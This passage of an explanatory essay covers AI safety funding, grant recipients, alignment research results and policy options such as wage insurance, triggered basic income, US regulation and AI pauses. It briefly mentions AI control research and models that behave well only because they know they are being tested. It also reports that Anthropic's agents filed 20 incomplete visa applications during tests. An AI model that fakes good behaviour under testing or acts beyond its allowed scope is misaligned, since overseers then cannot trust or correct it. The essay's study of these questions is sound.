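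Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The simple calculation supports this if "way bigger" means several times as much, but gives much less support to the 1% of GDP that Jones has in mind, over $310 billion a year. Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, could fund the research. He doesn't expect AI companies to solve the problem voluntarily, because a company that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage while its rivals carried on.

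### How much people actually spend

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private funder of AI safety work. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what the other funders give. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

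| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Including a few smaller funders, the total is roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, so the claim that little money goes to safety is becoming less true each year.

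The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. Its stake in the company is worth around $130 billion, and it has promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", though WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation hasn't said when it will give the money. It plans to give at least $1 billion this year across all its causes. In 2024 it gave only $7.6 million, and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that this included $1 million for an AI safety fund that has since disbanded.

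Governments spend much less on outside research. The Alignment Project has £27 million, including OpenAI's contribution. In the United States, a draft bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the government, $100 million a year. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains why Congress may not pass it.

The biggest gap in these figures is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests "heavily" in this work but doesn't give an amount. The companies may well spend more than all the charities together. It is also hard to say what should count as safety research, because making a chatbot follow instructions better improves both its safety and its sales.

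Spending on AI itself is far larger. American data centre construction alone, not counting the chips, reached an annual rate of $105 billion in October, nearly 60 times what the charities expect to give in 2026. The safety field is small by comparison, but it isn't necessarily too small. Airlines spend far more on planes and fuel than anybody spends on crash investigators, and flying is still very safe.

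### What the largest grants pay for

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants to be more confident than today's methods allow that it will be aligned. It plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to use AI to speed up both. Resolution describes its projects as bets "all of which could fail".

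Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. This is a sensible way to fund research under uncertainty, because Coefficient Giving can start now and use what it learns before paying the rest. Resolution would also count evidence of why alignment is hard as a result. Such evidence could be very valuable to a government deciding whether to allow a dangerous training run.

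Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. It works partly on "AI control", which means getting useful work from an AI safely even if the AI is misaligned. This research is less likely to become obsolete than a method for fixing one model's faults, because it assumes that such fixes may fail. But it still has to keep up with the abilities of new models.

Epoch AI, whose benchmark results appear throughout the evidence on AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. The grant pays for tests, data and research on the economics of AI. Epoch doesn't try to make AI safer directly, but it produces the kind of information that people hope to gain by waiting, and some of that information would never exist if everyone waited.

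Small organisations have trouble getting money from funders that make grants of this size. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that has a full-time team. The old fund has made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million since 2017. The new one is starting with about $1 million and will typically make grants of less than $150,000. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that large funders can later support only organisations that somebody helped to start.

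### Whether the research works

Researchers can make particular AI systems behave better, and AI can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable.

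The best methods significantly reduced all ten. The improvements also showed up on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents off with human researchers' ideas didn't help.

This is good evidence that money can buy progress, since a funder can pay for computing. But the word "well-characterized" in the title is important, because every failure in the experiment was one that a public benchmark could already measure. The most dangerous failure in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is an AI that behaves well because it knows people are testing it, and a better test score can't rule that out. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did poorly when nobody had told them what would count as a good answer, which is also the situation in much of alignment research.

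The result is also a reason to wait. If AI researchers keep getting better and cheaper, $1 million of computing will pay for more safety research in 2028 than it does today. Resolution prefers to start now because it thinks superintelligence might arrive within a few years. People who expect it much later have more reason to save some of their money.

Nobody has measured how much technical safety research lowers the risk of extinction. Funders can count papers, tools and investigations, but they can't observe whether the work prevented a catastrophe. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and hopes that a few great successes will make up for the rest. This approach is reasonable for start-up investors, who can eventually use profits to judge which investments succeeded, but safety funders have a much harder time telling a great success from a popular idea that made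 no difference.

### People, and the money behind them

The shortage of good people may be a more serious obstacle than the shortage of money. Coefficient Giving says it receives no promising applications for most of the work it would like to fund, such as software to prevent the theft of AI models, tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in real use, and better systems for reporting incidents. Its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that too few people can find and check projects for the philanthropists who want to fund them.

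If this is right, doubling the money won't double the research, and some of the extra money will only raise salaries. Coefficient Giving replies that money can create more capacity. It now looks for suitable founders and persuades them to start the organisations it wants, and it encourages existing groups to pay more for talented staff. EA Funds similarly argues that more people will leave secure jobs to start something if they can count on early funding. Both arguments are plausible, but building capacity this way takes time. Both organisations were also hiring or raising money when they made these arguments.

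Approving grants quickly and with little review is a good policy if AI is about to transform the world, but it is careless if there is plenty of time. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

Another objection is that safety money has helped to speed up AI. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 through their foundation. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Both companies stressed safety at the time, and both are now leaders in the race to build more powerful AI. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple own no stake in OpenAI and moved their Anthropic stake, worth about $500 million, into a non-profit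 vehicle so that any large profit would go to charity. This deals with the conflict of interest but doesn't answer the objection, because the companies have the technology no matter who receives the profits.

Today's large grants look less likely to have this effect. Resolution says it won't do large training runs, and Redwood studies how to restrain systems that other people build. But some risk remains, because a method that makes AI agents more trustworthy also makes companies more willing to use them. Even measuring progress can help developers, which is presumably one reason OpenAI paid for FrontierMath.

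The field also depends heavily on one funder. According to the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving provided nearly three quarters of the money in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026. It is Resolution's only funder so far. It also paid for the survey of economists by Karger and colleagues, and it is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet that reports on AI policy. If its staff misjudge which research matters, few other funders are large enough to correct the mistake.

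Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that additional funders could support areas and organisations that Coefficient Giving does not. Some groups have several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's supporters.

Much of the new money, however, would come from the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts those pledges at about $37.8 billion if the company goes public at its February valuation of $380 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, forecasts that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy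 if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Only part of that would go to AI safety.

Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of AI companies. A crash in AI shares could leave safety groups short of money just after they had expanded. Donors might also hesitate to fund research that could persuade a government to stop the company whose shares they hold. OpenAI says that its $7.5 million doesn't influence which projects the Alignment Project selects, and having someone other than the donor choose is probably the best protection available.

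The expected increase in funding also affects when funders should give. The charity director Jeff Kaufman has argued that if a great deal of money is about to arrive, a dollar does more good now than it will next year. This is right as long as new organisations can use the dollar well.

### Malaria nets

Money for safety research could also save lives elsewhere with much more certainty. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that the best charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 billion would save about 200,000 people. To save as many people alive today, on average, $1 billion of safety research would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about one in 41,000.

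This is a much harder standard than the risk reduction of one in 3.4 million that would satisfy an American cost-benefit analysis, because it compares safety research with an unusually good alternative. If the risk of extinction is 5%, the billion dollars would have to eliminate about 1/2,000 of it. If the risk is 0.38%, as the typical superforecaster thought, it would have to eliminate about 1/160. Someone who also values future generations would accept a far smaller reduction. For someone who counts only people alive today, the choice between nets and safety research is close enough to depend on estimates of effectiveness that nobody can check.

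Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and global health. It raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as it expects to commit to AI safety. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that the foundation's largest-ever grant from Coefficient Giving is paying for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Dividing the money is a reasonable response to this much uncertainty, though money spent on one cause is unavailable for the other.

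## Policy preparedness when the outcome is unknown

A country can have only one set of laws at a time, and its government has to choose them before it knows whether AI will bring abundance, catastrophe or little change. Without a reliable forecast, planners can adopt measures that would help in every scenario, agree in advance on warning signs that will trigger stronger measures, or keep open the choices they may want later.

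### Wage insurance, which helps whatever happens

People lose their jobs for many reasons, so helping them is useful whatever effect AI has. An American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade offered wage insurance, which paid older workers who took a lower-paid job part of the difference for a limited time. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, which found that such insurance shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised total earnings by over $18,000. The study also concluded that the insurance was self-financing, which is plausible because people who return to work sooner pay more tax and claim fewer benefits.

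Suppose a new scheme covered job losses from any cause and paid workers half the difference between their old and new pay for two years. If a million people a year had to take jobs paying $10,000 a year less, the scheme would cost $10 billion a year. If AI never displaced anyone, the money would go only to people who had lost their jobs for other reasons, so the government would have wasted very little. If AI displaced ten times as many people, spending would rise tenfold without a new law.

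But the scheme would be inadequate under full automation. If a machine could do any job for $4 an hour, getting back half their lost wages for two years would help workers little, and they would have no better job to look for.

### A basic income that waits for a signal

Congress could pass a basic income law now but start the payments only if the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work stayed far below normal for two years. The age limit would stop an ageing population from triggering the payments, and the two-year wait would rule out most recessions.

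If AI never replaced workers on that scale, the country would pay only to keep the system ready. A false alarm would be much more expensive, because giving about 270 million adults $12,000 each would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. Making the trigger less sensitive would reduce false alarms but leave people without help for longer.

The choice of warning sign also matters. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) suggests watching research breakthroughs, new products, financial markets and the use of AI across the economy. Warning signs currently conflict: AI has probably helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but unemployment is 4%. Employment is clearly the right sign to watch for basic income, but it would be a very poor warning of loss of control, which could happen while everyone still had a job.

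In a paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half of machine-learning researchers' work. Otherwise people may get used to each small advance and never agree that something serious is happening. But only AI companies have the data to tell when that point has arrived, and a company that would face strict rules at 50% has a reason to report a lower figure.

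### Keeping the ability to pause

A government that might one day want to pause AI development would need to know where the largest collections of chips were and how to check that other countries had paused too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing all this costs $2 billion a year for ten years, and that there is a 5% chance of needing a pause in that time. The $20 billion would be worth spending if the pause, when needed, were worth at least $400 billion. At $10 million per American life, a pause would be worth that much if it reduced the risk of extinction by only about one in 8,500.

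If nobody ever needs the pause, the $20 billion is gone, like the insurance premiums on a house that never burns down. But AI development continues in the meantime, so the country doesn't give up any cures or income. Preparing also creates a danger, because a list of every large data centre would be very useful to somebody planning a coup.

Keeping some options open requires almost no sacrifice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval. Nobody can send such probes yet, so a temporary ban would hurt no one, and it would prevent the first country able to send them from claiming other stars before anyone had discussed who should have them.

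### A century in a decade

Governments usually deal with a new technology by waiting for problems and then fixing them. In a March 2025 paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that an intelligence explosion wouldn't leave enough time to do this. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Once the two totals are similar, they think research would speed up so much that a century of technological progress would probably take less than a decade.

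One thought experiment illustrates faster technological progress by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Because people would still think at their normal speed, the effect would be the same as if technology had kept its normal pace but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

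MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI would speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. New ways to attack computers might therefore arrive well before new cures.

A sceptic might reply that only alignment needs attention now, because no other plan will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and an aligned superintelligence can solve the remaining problems better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some work. For example, they see little sense in spending heavily on searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find, and they think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait.

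Waiting for superintelligence to help doesn't work for dangers that arrive before it does. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that might have restored democracy. Waiting also doesn't work for tasks that take years however good the advice is, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing a bad leader. Early decisions can also last a very long time. The last major agreement on outer space, for example, has barely changed in nearly 60 years.

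Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources afterward to a 20% chance of having everything. They could therefore agree now that the winner would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. But after winning, a country would have little reason to keep that promise. The agreement would be worth much less in practice than it promises unless there is a way to enforce it against a country that has just become far stronger than all the others.

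Most of what MacAskill and Moorhouse would do now is cheaper than that. They want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, and they want officials who handle sensitive material to be able to use the best AI. They also want developers to decide in advance what an AI should do if a president's order might conflict with the Constitution. AI researchers could jointly refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they would have to organise soon, because threatening to resign won't give them leverage once AI can do their jobs.

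Better tools for civil servants would be useful even without an intelligence explosion, but laws on claiming asteroids might never be needed. The hardest trade-off is over access to the strongest AI. Wide access would make it harder for a small group to seize power, but easier for a terrorist to get help. MacAskill and Moorhouse would withhold particular knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons, but this would work only as well as the safeguards enforcing it.

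### Paying for abundance

Korinek explains the economic problem with a short history of scarcity. Before the Industrial Revolution land was scarce, and the population grew until most people earned just enough to survive. Then machines multiplied faster than people, labour became the scarce ingredient, and wages in rich countries rose about twentyfold. After AGI, with capable robots, he writes output as

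Y = A F(K, L + M).

Here A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and M is the work of AI and robots. Because L and M are added together, an extra worker is worth as much as an extra machine that does the same work. Firms can keep building machines, so labour stops being scarce.

Many institutions depend on the scarcity of labor. Governments tax wages, schools prepare people for jobs, and most families get their share of what the economy produces through wages. Korinek lists eight policy areas that would need rethinking, including income distribution, education, competition law, political stability and global governance. According to Karger and colleagues, his proposals range from a universal basic income to global rules for AI.

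Governments could start with taxes. Karger and colleagues cite Abbott and Bogenschneider, who argue that tax systems favour machines because firms can deduct the cost of automation while governments tax labour. If an American firm can pay a worker $50,000 or rent a machine that does the same job for $52,000, payroll tax adds about $3,800 to the cost of the worker, so the firm chooses the machine even though it uses up more resources. Correcting this would be sensible even if AI never improved, but overcorrecting would discourage useful automation.

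In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income, and 13.7% supported a job guarantee, under which the government would offer work to anyone who wanted it. The public favoured targeted help like retraining, but also supported basic income and a job guarantee.

The best policy depends heavily on how fast AI takes over work. Suppose a $10,000 course raises a worker's pay by $3,000 a year. The worker gains $50,000 overall if the new job lasts 20 years, but loses $4,000 if a machine takes the job after two. Basic income makes more sense if AI takes over quickly. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would take a tenth of today's GDP, and most of the money would go to people who already have jobs. If GDP were ten times as large, the same payments would take 1%, and many people would have no other income.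 A government could easily afford the payments, provided it could still tax the owners of the machines.

The economists' answers therefore fit their forecasts, since they expected growth of only about 3.5% even if AI advanced rapidly. The public's answers are harder to explain this way. In the rapid scenario, the public expected a smaller fall than economists did in the share of adults working or looking for work, yet was keener on guaranteeing everyone a job. The public may value security more than economists do, or worry less about the cost.

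### What was in force or agreed by December 2026

For catastrophe, the existing measures mostly make AI companies assess their own models and tell somebody what they find.

| Measure | What it involves | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks | Binding, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
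| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies promise internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments discuss risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents | No binding limits on AI |

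The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company planning to spend billions on a model would hardly notice a fine of that size, so SB 53 has to work mainly through publicity.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House accord with Donald Trump on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and, to some extent, its own tests.

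The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but missing them carries no legal penalty.

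Stronger rules may follow. Trump's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is due to report around the beginning of February. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is considering whether to require companies to disclose incidents. One reason is that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Clayton said companies are responsible if their products do that.

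Congress has not decided how far states may regulate AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a plan to make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

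Industry groups want one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed a proposal to limit state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". His objection is strong when nobody knows which danger will come first, because fifty states can try different rules and copy the ones that work. However, a state can't do much about an AI trained elsewhere, and Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

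November's elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he vetoed a strict law, Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

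The United States and China announced their AI dialogue in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to test advanced models and how to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

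Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The summit came days after new American limits on chip exports and ended without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An incident channel is still worth having, because a country whose computers are under attack by AI agents may need to know quickly whether a government sent them.

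### Whether to slow down

The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Common Dreams reports that it would ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who criticised Wang's statement, wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an international pause with China.

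Amodei's proposal is milder. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Companies have also paused on their own. OpenAI stopped some of its training in August and again in September, after the incidents involving its agents, and Anthropic followed in November with its delay of at least six weeks. These decisions show that a leading company can stop for a while without collapsing. But the company that starts a pause also decides when it ends. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it now says it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Agreeing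 on warning signs in advance is of limited use if a company can change its planned response before they appear.

If human-level AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths worldwide, a six-week delay would lead to about 700,000 more deaths. It would also postpone any rise in income, which matters most to the poor. These harms are serious, but a pause at one company wouldn't necessarily delay human-level AI by the full length of the pause, and in Bostrom's model a delay that makes AI safer can save more lives than it loses.

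Rivalry with China is a stronger argument against a long unilateral pause than against a short one. If American companies were eight months ahead, a six-week pause would use up less than a fifth of their lead, but a two-year pause would put China ahead. A joint pause would avoid this, but each side would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is worried about existential risk too. That worry gives China a reason to negotiate, though not necessarily to accept inspectors in its data centres.

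Slowing AI development could also entrench today's leaders. If governments banned new large training runs, the companies with the best models would keep them, and nobody else could catch up. A limit on how capable any model may be would instead stop the leaders from advancing while others caught up. Regulators would then have more companies with models near the limit to watch.
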